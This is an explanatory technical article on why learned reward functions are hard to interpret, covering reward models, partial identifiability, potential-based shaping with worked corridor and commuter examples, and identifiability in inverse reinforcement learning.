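# Why a Learned Reward Is Hard to Read: Reward Shaping and Partial Identifiability

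## Reward functions and what it means to read one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that plays a game or steers a robot, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number assigned to each step of the agent's behaviour by a rule called the reward function. In a game, the designer can use the score as the reward. Nobody knows how to write a reward function for driving considerately or answering a question well, so researchers infer one from people's demonstrations of the task or their judgments of which of two attempts was better. The result is often a reward model, a neural network trained to serve as the reward function.

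Many different reward functions produce the same best behaviour or fit the same data equally well. Someone who reads a learned reward as a numerical description of what training will push an agent towards may therefore infer goals that neither the data nor the behaviour supports.

### States, actions and returns

In a model of a commuter's weekday morning, the state is the commuter's situation at a given moment: at home, at the bus stop, at the office on time, or at the office late. At home, the commuter can cycle to work or walk to the bus stop. Each action leads to a next state, which may depend on chance. The triple of state, action and next state, written (s, a, s′), is called a transition. In this example, the bus gets in on time on 80 percent of days and the bicycle always does. The reward function R(s, a, s′) might give 0 for walking to the stop, 10 for a bus ride that ends on time,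 5 for a ride that ends late, and 6 for cycling, which is tiring.

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return is the sum of rewards along a course of behaviour after this discounting:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

With γ = 0.9, taking the bus has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 on a good day and 4.5 on a bad day.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, such as "always take the bus". The value of a state under a policy is the average return from that state, here 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 8.1 at home. The Q-function gives the average return from taking an action first and following the policy afterwards, which for cycling is 6. The advantage of an action is its Q-function value minus the value of the state. Cycling has an advantage of 6 − 8.1 = −2.1, so a commuter who cycled today would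 do 2.1 worse than by keeping to the usual policy. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return. In this town, always taking the bus is optimal.

Language models go through a version of the same process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps: developers train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The reward model takes a prompt x and a whole response y and returns a single score r(x, y). In terms of the commuter example, the prompt is the state and the whole response is one action, after which the episode ends, so there are no later rewards to discount. The training data are pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. Developers usually interpret them through the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes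 that the probability of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of their difference in reward. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes the reward model's score as a proxy for human judgment. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, explains that an ordinary language model ends in a distribution over some 50,000 possible next tokens, whereas a typical reward model ends in one weighted sum of its final internal activations.

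### Why inspect the reward itself

Researchers usually check a learned reward indirectly, by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Training a policy often takes a lot of compute, and a bad result is hard to interpret. Jenner and Gleave (2022) point out in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* that a policy may perform badly because the reward is bad or because training failed to optimise a good reward.

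A good result can also mislead. Gleave and colleagues imagine an agent that can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, so the check reveals no error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite. One could also test the policy in other environments, but the ones that matter are often hard to list in advance, and training a policy in each is typically infeasible.

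In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) add the more hopeful reason that a goal may be simpler than the means of reaching it. A passenger whose friend is driving to the airport through an unfamiliar city can predict that they will arrive there without being able to predict the turns. Michaud et al. expect this gap to widen as agents grow more capable, since human objectives stay about as complicated as before. This is a conjecture, and their own experiments show that a learned reward can be strange even in a very small environment.

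In one experiment by Michaud and colleagues, an agent had to reach a goal block, which was placed at random in one of two corners of a grid. The true reward was 1 on reaching the block and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a network to reproduce that reward, then measured which pixels its output depended on. The network had learned a different rule, roughly "0 if a goal block is visible, 1 if not", which works because an agent standing on the block hides it. They confirmed this with hand-made images. When the block was deleted from the picture, the output was close to 1 even though the agent had not reached a goal. In a second grid, with a block in both corners, the outputs changed to about 0 on a block and slightly below 0 elsewhere. In both grids, policies trained on the learned reward still earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the correct one. The researchers also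 describe a world where the learned reward would fail because an object there erases all the goal blocks, and an agent trained on that reward would go straight to the object.

Far less interpretability work exists on reward models than on policies; Jenner and Gleave knew of only a handful of studies in 2022. In April 2026, Nadaf still described the study of the computations inside reward models, called mechanistic evaluation, as "almost non-existent".

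### Three questions in one

The question "What does this reward value?" combines three questions: which behaviour the reward favours, what its training data establish, and what its individual numbers mean. In the grid experiment, the reward favoured going to the goal, but an output of 1 did not mean that the agent had arrived there.

Which behaviour is best depends on the environment as well as the reward function. Taking the bus is best under the commuter's reward function when the bus is on time on 80 percent of days. If that falls to 20 percent, the bus is worth 0.9 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5) = 5.4, less than the 6 for cycling, so cycling is best under the same reward function.

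Suppose an observer has watched the commuter take the bus every working day for ten years and wants to infer the reward, a task called inverse reinforcement learning. The record fits a commuter who hates cycling, one who enjoys buses, and one who would switch to the bicycle if the service got slightly worse. Another ten years of the same behavior would not show which description is right. A learning algorithm must still output something, and its output depends partly on its design. Gleave and colleagues mention maximum entropy methods, which select a single reward function that fits the demonstrations, and Bayesian methods, which return a probability distribution over the candidates. A single reward function looks more definite than a distribution, but it is based on the same evidence.

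The individual numbers are the most misleading part of a reward function. If the reward for an on-time bus ride changed from 10 to 8 and the reward for a late one from 5 to 13, the average would still be 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 13 = 9, so every value, Q-value and advantage in the example would stay the same. Yet anyone reading the new numbers would conclude that the commuter likes being late, and nothing the commuter does in this town could refute that. The two reward functions would lead to different choices if the bus began to run late four days in five, when the original would favour the bicycle and the altered one would still favour the bus. This kind of change, which moves reward among the possible next states of an action while keeping its expected value fixed, is called S′-redistribution. Potential shaping, which adjusts each step's reward according to the states it joins, can make a reward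 just as hard to read.

The scale of a reward function also makes it hard to interpret. Nadaf ran two open reward models on pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test set. On the pairs about helpfulness, the average gap between the preferred and the rejected response was 6.4 for a Skywork model and 0.08 for ArmoRM, a model with nineteen separate objectives. This doesn't mean that the Skywork model's preference for helpful answers is eighty times as strong, because multiplying all of a model's scores by a positive constant changes every gap without changing how the responses are ranked.

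### When the data suffice for a use

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) offers a framework that separates these questions. It treats data sources and uses of the reward alike, as functions that take a reward function as input. A data source f maps a reward function R to the data that R would generate, such as an expert's policy or a set of comparisons. A use g maps R to whatever someone wants from it, such as an optimal policy.

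Any such function f sorts all reward functions into groups. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are in the same group when f(R₁) = f(R₂), which means data from that source cannot be used to tell them apart. Each group is an equivalence class, and Skalse and colleagues call the full set of groups the invariance partition of f.

Suppose the true reward function is R\*. The learner observes f(R\*), and with unlimited data it should learn some R′ for which f(R′) = f(R\*). The data give no reason to choose one member of R\*'s class over another. If the class has more than one member, the reward is partially identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data only narrow it to a set of candidates. Learning R′ instead of R\* is harmless for a use g whenever g(R′) = g(R\*). The groups under g therefore describe the use's ambiguity tolerance, which is the set of changes to a reward that make no difference to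 that use.

The data suffice for the use when every group under f lies inside a group under g. In symbols, for all R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) ⟹ g(R₁) = g(R₂),

which Skalse and colleagues write as f ≤ g and read as "f is no more ambiguous than g".

As a small example, suppose the agent picks one of the three destinations A, B and C and collects the reward for it. Suppose also that only three reward functions are possible.

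| Destination | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If the data consist of the agent's choice when all destinations are open, all three reward functions fall into one group, because each leads to A. These data are enough to send another agent to the best destination when all are open, since that use also puts all three functions in one group. They are not enough to choose a destination when A is closed. R₁ and R₂ then lead to B and R₃ leads to C, so this use has two groups, {R₁, R₂} and {R₃}, and the data's single group does not fit inside either.

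Better data, such as a full ranking of the destinations, helps by separating the reward functions into exactly the groups {R₁, R₂} and {R₃}, which is enough for the case where A is closed. But a full ranking is not enough to report how much reward B carries, because the three reward functions give different answers (5, 10 and 0) and the ranking cannot distinguish R₁ from R₂.

Interpreting every number in a learned reward is itself a very demanding use of it, because it requires data that single out one reward function exactly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, draw a related distinction between two reasons for inferring a reward. Whether the inferred preferences are the demonstrator's own matters little if the aim is to copy the demonstrator's behaviour, but is crucial if the aim is to understand the demonstrator.

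Anything computed from an object is at least as ambiguous as the object itself. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then h(f(R₁)) = h(f(R₂)) for any further calculation h, so no processing can recover a distinction that f has lost. For instance, the value of a state under an optimal policy is the highest optimal Q-value among its actions, so if the optimal Q-function is too ambiguous for some purpose, the state values are too. Similarly, an inspection tool can describe the learned R′ in great detail, but any detail on which the members of R′'s class differ comes from the learning algorithm and not from the data.

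Two data sources can also be ambiguous in different ways, so that each rules out some reward functions the other allows. Q-values rule out potential shaping but leave S′-redistribution open, while the returns of whole episodes rule out S′-redistribution but leave some potential shaping open. Combining such sources leaves fewer candidate reward functions than either one does alone. Skalse and colleagues are cautious about how much this helps, because most of the sources they study have similar ambiguities within a single environment. They see more promise in data from several environments.

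How much the ambiguity of a learned reward matters depends heavily on how the reward is used. Skalse and colleagues find that most common data sources suffice for computing an optimal policy within one fixed environment, even when they reveal little about individual reward values. This finding does not carry over when people learn a reward in one environment and apply it in another. How much the ambiguity matters also depends on how the demonstrator weighs the future. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, study agents that do not discount by a constant factor per step, and conclude that demonstrations alone can be too little to characterise such agents' preferences.

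The ordering f ≤ g shows whether an ambiguity matters for a use, but not how large it is. To measure its size, Skalse and Abate choose a measure of distance between reward functions and define the diameter of a class as the greatest distance (strictly, the supremum) between any two of its members. The largest diameter across all classes measures the worst-case ambiguity of a data source, and the smallest measures the best case. A data source whose classes all have small diameters may still fail to distinguish two reward functions that a particular use needs to separate, so the diameters do not replace the ordering.

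All of this assumes unlimited data and a correct model of how the demonstrator behaves. The classes therefore describe the best case, and a finite data set will generally leave more candidate rewards. A wrong model of the demonstrator is worse, because the learner may then infer a class that does not contain the true reward. People do not always act optimally, and their mistakes do not follow a simple formula. Skalse and Abate find that the standard models of behaviour tolerate some errors of this kind, but that even a slightly wrong discount factor or set of transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

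## A shaped reward in a four-state corridor

Potential shaping can make a reward function that rewards only reaching a goal look as if it rewards moving away from it, without changing the best behaviour. A corridor with four states, A, B, C and G, shows this. In A, B and C the agent can step left or right, and a step left from A leaves it where it is. G is the goal and a terminal state. The reward is 1 for entering G and 0 for every other step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Walking straight from A to G takes three steps and has a return of 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. An agent that never reaches G gets 0.

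Shaping starts from a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state and zero to terminal states. Let Φ(A) = 4, Φ(B) = 2, Φ(C) = 1 and Φ(G) = 0. The shaped reward for a step from s to s′ is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For the step from A to B, this gives 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 4 = −2.2. The table lists all six possible steps and their advantages under the optimal policy of always walking right.

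| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Advantage (both rewards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 0 | −2.2 | 0 |
| B → C | 0 | −1.1 | 0 |
| C → G | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B → A | 0 | +1.6 | −0.171 |
| C → B | 0 | +0.8 | −0.19 |
| A → A (stay) | 0 | −0.4 | −0.081 |

An agent that maximises the shaped reward walks to G, but someone who saw only the rewards would probably conclude that its job is to retreat. Only the two backward steps earn positive rewards. The first two steps towards G carry a penalty, and arriving at G earns nothing.

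Under the shaped reward, walking from A to G returns −2.2 + 0.9 × (−1.1) + 0.81 × 0 = −3.19. Staying at A forever gives −0.4 per step, for a discounted total of −0.4 / (1 − 0.9) = −4. An agent could also pace between A and B, getting 1.6 for each step back but −2.2 for each step forward. One round trip from A is worth −2.2 + 0.9 × 1.6 = −0.76, and an endless series of them comes to −0.76 / (1 − 0.81) = −4. Under the original reward, the three returns were 0.81, 0 and 0. Each has fallen by exactly 4, which is Φ(A), so walking to G is still best and the other two still tie.

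### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this holds for any potential and any environment. The proof needs only the sum of the shaping terms along a course of behaviour s₀, s₁, …, s_N:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If the episode ends at s_N, then Φ(s_N) is zero. If it never ends, γᴺ shrinks towards zero as N grows, and the last potential disappears as long as Φ is bounded. In both cases only −Φ(s₀) remains:

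G′ = G − Φ(s₀).

The agent does not choose its starting state, so every policy loses the same amount. This is still true when actions have random outcomes, because subtracting a constant from every possible return lowers the average by that constant. If the starting state is random, every policy loses the average potential of the starting states.

The word "potential" comes from physics, where the energy needed to move an object against gravity depends on its starting and ending heights, not on its path. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) makes the analogy exact by defining a discounted version of calculus in which the shaping term is the gradient of the potential.

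Klassen (2016) gives another proof in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper. The optimal Q-function is the only solution of the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to its expected reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, so the optimal Q-function for the shaped reward is the original minus Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, the best action does not change. Klassen adds that the same identity holds for any policy's Q-function, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal and falls short of the optimum by the same amount.

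### The converse

Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse. If an added reward F(s, a, s′) cannot be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any potential Φ, then there is some environment, meaning some choice of transition probabilities and task reward, in which adding F changes which policies are optimal. The converse does not imply that F changes them in every environment, or even in most.

When actions have no random outcomes, the argument is short. Set the task reward to zero everywhere, so that every policy is optimal. If adding F leaves the optimal policies unchanged, every policy must be optimal under F alone, and so all actions in a state must be equally good. Writing V(s) for the value of a state under F, this means that

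F(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) = V(s)

for every possible step. Rearranged, F is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with Φ = −V. An added reward that never changes the optimal policies must therefore be potential shaping.

With random outcomes, the equation has to hold only on average over the next states, which allows S′-redistribution. An example is the commuter's altered reward, which gives 2 less for an on-time bus ride and 8 more for a late one. Both rides start at the bus stop and end the episode, so potential shaping would have to change both rewards by the same amount. The two changes cancel on average only if the bus is on time on 80 percent of days, so this added reward is not safe in every environment.

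The 1999 converse covers environments in which any state can lead to any other. This is a weakness, because designers usually know something about their environment. A shaping term for the corridor doesn't need to be safe in a world where the agent can jump from A to G. Jenner and colleagues prove that the converse still holds when the designer has this kind of partial knowledge. They assume that some transitions are impossible and require only that, wherever two next states are possible, different actions could lead to them. Under these assumptions, potential shaping with a bounded potential is the only added reward that is safe in every environment consistent with what the designer knows.

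Other added rewards can fail, as a well-known example shows. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for driving towards the goal without penalising it for driving away. As Klassen recounts, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. A similar failure occurs in the corridor if each step to the right earns a bonus of 0.5 and steps to the left carry no penalty. Walking from A to G is worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.81 × 1.5 ≈ 2.17, while walking to C and pacing between C and B forever is worth about 2.87.

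A quick way to check whether an added reward could be potential shaping is to compare two-step routes with the same start and end. Jenner and colleagues call a pair of such routes a diamond. Potential shaping must add the same amount to both routes. In the corridor, going from B to A and back adds 1.6 + 0.9 × (−2.2) = −0.38, and going from B to C and back adds −1.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.38. The bonus of 0.5 fails the check because it adds 0.45 to the first route and 0.5 to the second. Passing the check proves that an added reward is potential shaping only in environments with enough diamonds. The corridor has too few, because no two-step route from C through B ends in the same state as the route from C through G.

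The converse concerns rewards that must be safe across many environments. In one fixed environment with one fixed task, many other changes leave the optimal policy alone. For example, a penalty of 100 for each step left, including the attempt to go left at A, is not potential shaping, but the agent would still walk to G. Skalse and colleagues characterise all such changes. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies when some function Ψ satisfies

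E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. Here E is the average over the next state S′, and Ψ is the new optimal value function. In the corridor with the penalty, Ψ is 0.81 at A, 0.9 at B and 1 at C, as it was without the penalty. However, the penalty changes how the worse policies compare. Staying at A used to tie with pacing between A and B, and now it is worse, because it incurs the penalty on every step instead of every second one. Potential shaping preserves the order of all policies.

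### Which readings survive

Shaping also preserves the differences in return between policies. Walking from A to G gives a return 0.81 higher than staying at A under both rewards. The advantages in the table are also unchanged, because shaping lowers the Q-function and the value of the state by the same amount, Φ(s). The step from B to A has the largest shaped reward, 1.6, but its advantage is −0.171, so an agent that steps back once before walking to G gets a return 0.171 lower. Entering G has a shaped reward of 0 but is still the best action at C.

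Shaping does not preserve the sign or size of individual rewards. Multiplying the potential by 100 would raise the reward for retreating from B to 160, and the agent would still walk to G. Shaping also does not preserve sparsity, the share of steps with no reward. The original reward is zero on five of the six steps, while the shaped reward is zero only on the step into G. A reader who looks for the goal where the rewards are largest would place it at A, and a reader who assumes that a step with no reward is unimportant would dismiss the only step the designer cared about.

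Comparisons between states are also unreliable. Under the original reward, the optimal value is 0.81 at A and 1 at C, so starting at C is worth 0.19 more. Under the shaped reward, the values are −3.19 and 0, so starting at C appears to be worth 3.19 more. A different potential could make A appear to be the better starting state.

Shaping leaves some information in the reward table unchanged. The table has six entries, and a designer can freely choose three potentials, those of A, B and C. That leaves three independent facts about the reward, which the three nonzero advantages express. No single entry contains these facts, so recovering them requires knowing which steps are possible and combining the rewards of several steps. One way to remove the part that shaping can change is to put the reward into a standard form, which selects one reward from each group of equivalent rewards.

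### When the guarantee fails

The cancellation in the proof depends on several conditions, and a small mistake in any of them can change the best policy.

The discount factor in the shaping term must match the one the agent uses. Suppose the designer computes the shaped rewards with γ = 0.9 but trains the agent with a discount factor of 0.8. Walking from A is then worth −2.2 + 0.8 × (−1.1) = −3.08, and staying is worth −0.4 / (1 − 0.8) = −2, so the agent stays. Under the original reward, an agent with a discount factor of 0.8 would have walked. Omitting the discount factor from the shaping term, which leaves Φ(s′) − Φ(s), is just as harmful. Staying at A is then worth 0, while walking to G is worth −2.9. Without discounting, the last potential does not shrink toward zero over time, and the usual theory assumes that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state.

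The potential must also be zero wherever an episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) illustrates this with an agent that chooses between two terminal states, one worth 0 and the other worth 100. If their potentials are 1000 and 10, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, plus the same constant. The agent picks the state worth 0 whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1, because the term γᴺΦ(s_N) now depends on where the agent ends up.

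The problem can arise with a single goal too. If Φ(G) were −2 in the corridor, the return from walking would fall to −4.65, below the −4 for staying. If the agent remained in G and the shaping continued, each further step would earn 0.9 × (−2) − (−2) = 0.2, and over an infinite future these rewards would restore the original ranking. But the episode ends at G, so the agent never receives them.

Time limits create terminal states that are easy to overlook. When a designer stops every episode after a fixed number of steps, whichever state the agent ends in counts as terminal for that episode. With a limit of ten steps, staying at A in the shaped corridor gives a return of −0.4 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ −2.61, which is higher than the −3.19 from walking to G. The agent prefers to stay for any limit up to fifteen steps. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero for whichever state an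 episode stops in. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. He had earlier suggested removing the shaping term from the final step instead, but this doesn't work because the total shaping reward then depends on the potential of the second-to-last state.

Third, the potential must depend only on the state. If it also depends on the action, the leftover term becomes −Φ(s₀, a₀), which the agent can change by choosing a different first action. Suppose the potential is −1 for stepping left at A and 0 for everything else. Staying at A forever then has a return of 1, which is higher than the 0.81 for walking. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes that advice of this kind is sound only if it affects how the agent selects actions and is not added to the reward.

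The potential can change over time, as long as each step uses its value at s when the agent leaves s and its value at s′ when the agent arrives there. Each step then starts with the number the previous step ended with, so the terms still cancel. Bahrpeyma warns that the terms no longer match if a program stores old experience and later recomputes only the arrival term.

The proof assumes a bounded potential, which is always true when there are finitely many states. *Operator-Theoretic Foundations and Policy Gradient Methods for General MDPs with Unbounded Costs* (2026) extends shaping to environments with general state spaces and unbounded costs, but only for potentials that preserve the structure of the cost function.

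### Equivalent rewards can be easy or hard to learn from

The theorem concerns which policies are best, not how quickly an algorithm finds them. Designers use shaping mainly because it can speed up learning, but the corridor's potential slows it down.

Value iteration is a planning algorithm that starts by setting every state's value to zero. In each sweep, it updates each state's value to the highest available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. With the original reward, three sweeps are enough for it to select the step right in all three states, because information about the goal spreads back one state per sweep. With the shaped reward, it needs sixteen sweeps, one more than the longest time limit at which staying at A looked best, because each sweep extends the algorithm's planning by one step.

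Wiewiora explains this kind of effect in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. He proves that an agent that learns from shaped rewards makes the same updates as one that learns from the original rewards but starts with Q-values equal to the potential. Shaping the corridor is therefore equivalent to starting the agent with Q-values of 4 in A, 2 in B and 1 in C, which it has to unlearn before it can find the goal. Bahrpeyma limits the result to agents that store a separate value for each state and action, and to ways of choosing actions that ignore a constant added to every action's value in a state, so it does not automatically extend to neural networks.

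The ideal potential is the optimal value function, here 0.81, 0.9 and 1. With this potential, every step right has a shaped reward of 0 and every step left has a negative one, equal to its advantage in the table. Value iteration then finds the best policy in a single sweep, and an agent could act optimally by choosing the largest immediate reward. This version of the reward is also much easier to read. Computing this potential requires solving the task, so designers use rough estimates instead. In one grid world that Klassen describes, each step has a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80 percent of the time. The potential is minus the estimated number of remaining steps, which is the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

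Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of balancing a pole on a cart, where the only original reward is a penalty for crashing. Shaping based on the pole's angle lets the agent discover early that tipping over is bad. According to the slides, a poor potential can waste exploration and slow learning, but the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same.

Experiments in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) show how much the form of a reward can affect learning in practice. A language model wrote extra rewards for agents that learn to solve grid puzzles. In one puzzle, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Agents that received only the reward for finishing succeeded in 2.3 percent of episodes at the end of training. After the language model had revised its extra rewards in response to failed trial runs, the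 success rate was 97.6 percent. In an easier puzzle about avoiding lava, the model's first attempt lowered the average success rate from 64.4 to 38.2 percent, although results varied widely between runs. These extra rewards were not potential-based, so the theorem does not guarantee that they preserve the optimal policy, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that they do. The experiments therefore do not measure the effect of shaping alone.

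## A reward inferred from demonstrations

The designer of the corridor knew the reward before shaping it, whereas inverse reinforcement learning has to infer the reward from an expert's behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover a controller's cost function from its optimal policy. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s because they wanted to predict how people would act after a change in economic policy, and a record of past behaviour is not enough for that.

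To infer a reward, the observer needs demonstrations, a description of the environment and a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the expert chooses actions given a reward. Suppose the observer has seen enough demonstrations to know the exact probability of every action in every state, and also knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor. How much the observer can then learn about the reward depends mostly on the behavioural model.

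### A perfect expert reveals very little

Suppose an expert in the corridor always steps right, and the observer assumes that the expert is optimal. Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal policy determines the reward only up to optimality-preserving changes, the large family described earlier with the function Ψ. In the corridor, the observer can choose any numbers for Ψ(A), Ψ(B) and Ψ(C), with Ψ(G) = 0. The reward for each step right must then equal Ψ(s) − 0.9Ψ(s′), and the reward for each step left can be any number below Ψ(s) − 0.9Ψ(s′). The demonstrations therefore show only that the advantage of stepping left is negative in each of the three states. Shaping cannot change these advantages, but the observer still cannot tell from the demonstrations how large they are.

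The theorem assumes that the expert takes every optimal action with positive probability. Without this assumption, an action the expert never takes might still be optimal, and a reward of zero everywhere would fit any behaviour. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be demanding, but making it wrongly does little harm if the aim is to compute a good policy, because the learned reward will not make a bad action optimal.

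An observer who sees only the expert's journeys learns even less. If every journey starts at B, an optimal expert never visits A, so the reward for staying at A could be 10 per step. Staying there forever would then be worth 100, and the step from B to A would need a penalty of more than 89.1 to explain why the expert never goes there. This reward fits every journey the observer has seen.

### A noisy expert reveals more

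Many algorithms assume that the expert makes mistakes, but makes worse ones less often. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βA(s, a)), where A is the optimal advantage and β, the inverse temperature, measures how reliably the expert picks the better action. With β = 10 and the original corridor reward, this expert steps left 31 percent of the time at A, 15 percent at B and 13 percent at C. The observer can calculate the advantages from these frequencies. At A, the advantage of staying is ln(0.31/0.69)/10, or about −0.08.

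A second common model is the maximum-causal-entropy expert, who maximises the return plus 1/β times the entropy of the policy, a measure of its randomness. Unlike the Boltzmann-rational expert, this expert takes its future random choices into account when choosing an action.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the behaviour of either kind of expert determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. A perfect expert leaves much more ambiguity, because it makes no mistakes that would show how much worse the bad actions are. But the result requires the observer to know β. Doubling every reward and halving β gives the same behaviour, so an observer who doesn't know β cannot tell a careless expert with strong preferences from a careful one with weak preferences.

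### The policy as its own reward

For the entropy-maximising expert, a short calculation gives every reward that fits. Let r(s, a) be the expected reward of an action, averaged over the possible next states. This average already ignores S′-redistribution. The expert maximises the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ [r(sₜ, aₜ) − (1/β) log π(aₜ|sₜ)].

Let V(s) be the highest value of this sum from state s, and let Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. The best policy is then

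π(a|s) = exp(β[Q(s, a) − V(s)]).

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer knows π but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that this gap cannot be closed. Replace V with any function ν of the state, and the formula

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]

gives a reward for which π is the best policy and ν is the value function. To check this, put the new reward into the definition of Q with V = ν. The terms in ν(s′) cancel, leaving Q(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + ν(s), and the policy formula returns π. The only requirement on π is that every action has a positive probability.

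Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards but only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the action probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n free numbers, one value of ν per state. The corridor has three states, so three numbers are free, the same number that shaping could change.

The table shows three rewards for an expert who steps right 90 percent of the time in every state, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. The first uses ν = 0. The second uses ν values of about 1.10, 1.10 and 1.11 at A, B and C, and the third uses −4, −2 and −1.

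| Step | Probability | Log-policy reward | Goal-like reward | Retreat-like reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0 | −2.31 |
| B → C | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0 | −1.21 |
| C → G | 0.9 | −0.11 | 1 | −1.11 |
| A → A (stay) | 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.19 | −2.70 |
| B → A | 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.19 | −0.70 |
| C → B | 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.19 | −1.50 |

All three rewards produce the same behaviour. Someone reading the goal-like reward would conclude that the expert wants to reach G and dislikes turning back, but the retreat-like reward is highest for the step from B back to A.

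The log-policy reward is the logarithm of the policy, divided by β. It is higher for actions the expert takes more often, so reading it adds nothing to reading the policy. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove a related equivalence in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning searches only among log-policy rewards, it is equivalent, even on a finite data set, to maximum-likelihood behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to demonstrations without using a reward. Any advantage of inverse reinforcement learning must therefore come from what the observer assumes about the reward. In their comparison, it is the better choice when a simple reward explains the expert's behaviour but the policy is hard to describe directly.

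### A changed environment

People often want a reward instead of a policy because they hope to use it in a new environment. The log-policy reward fails at this. Suppose someone swaps the controls in the corridor, so that the "right" button now moves the agent left. Under the log-policy reward, the value function is still zero in every state, as it would be for any transitions. An entropy-maximising agent therefore repeats the old policy, pressing "right" 90 percent of the time and mostly moving away from G. An agent with a reward of 1 for entering G would learn to press "left" instead.

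S′-redistribution causes a separate problem when the environment changes. The commuter's bus rides, worth 10 on time and 5 late, averaged 9 when the bus was on time on 80 percent of days. Any rewards x for an on-time ride and y for a late one fit the same behaviour as long as 0.8x + 0.2y = 9. Two pairs that meet this condition are x = −21, y = 129 and x = 44, y = −131. If the bus is then on time on only 20 percent of days, the true average falls to 6, but an algorithm that had learned the first pair would predict 99, and one that had learned the second would predict −96.

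Skalse and colleagues prove the general version. The true reward, the old and new transition probabilities, and a target number for each state and action can all be arbitrary. There is always a reward that differs from the true one only by S′-redistribution in the old environment, but whose expected value in the new environment equals the target wherever the transition probabilities changed. For each state and action where they changed, this reward must satisfy two linear equations, one for the old average and one for the new. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. The result covers every data source that one could compute from a Q-function, including all the experts described so far.

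The theorem applies however small the change is, but a small change can move the average far only if the rewards are extreme. If punctuality falls from 80 to 79 percent, predicting an average of 99 requires a reward of −1,791 for an on-time ride and 7,209 for a late one. An observer who knows that both rewards lie between 0 and 20 can rule out these values and conclude that the average would move by at most 0.2.

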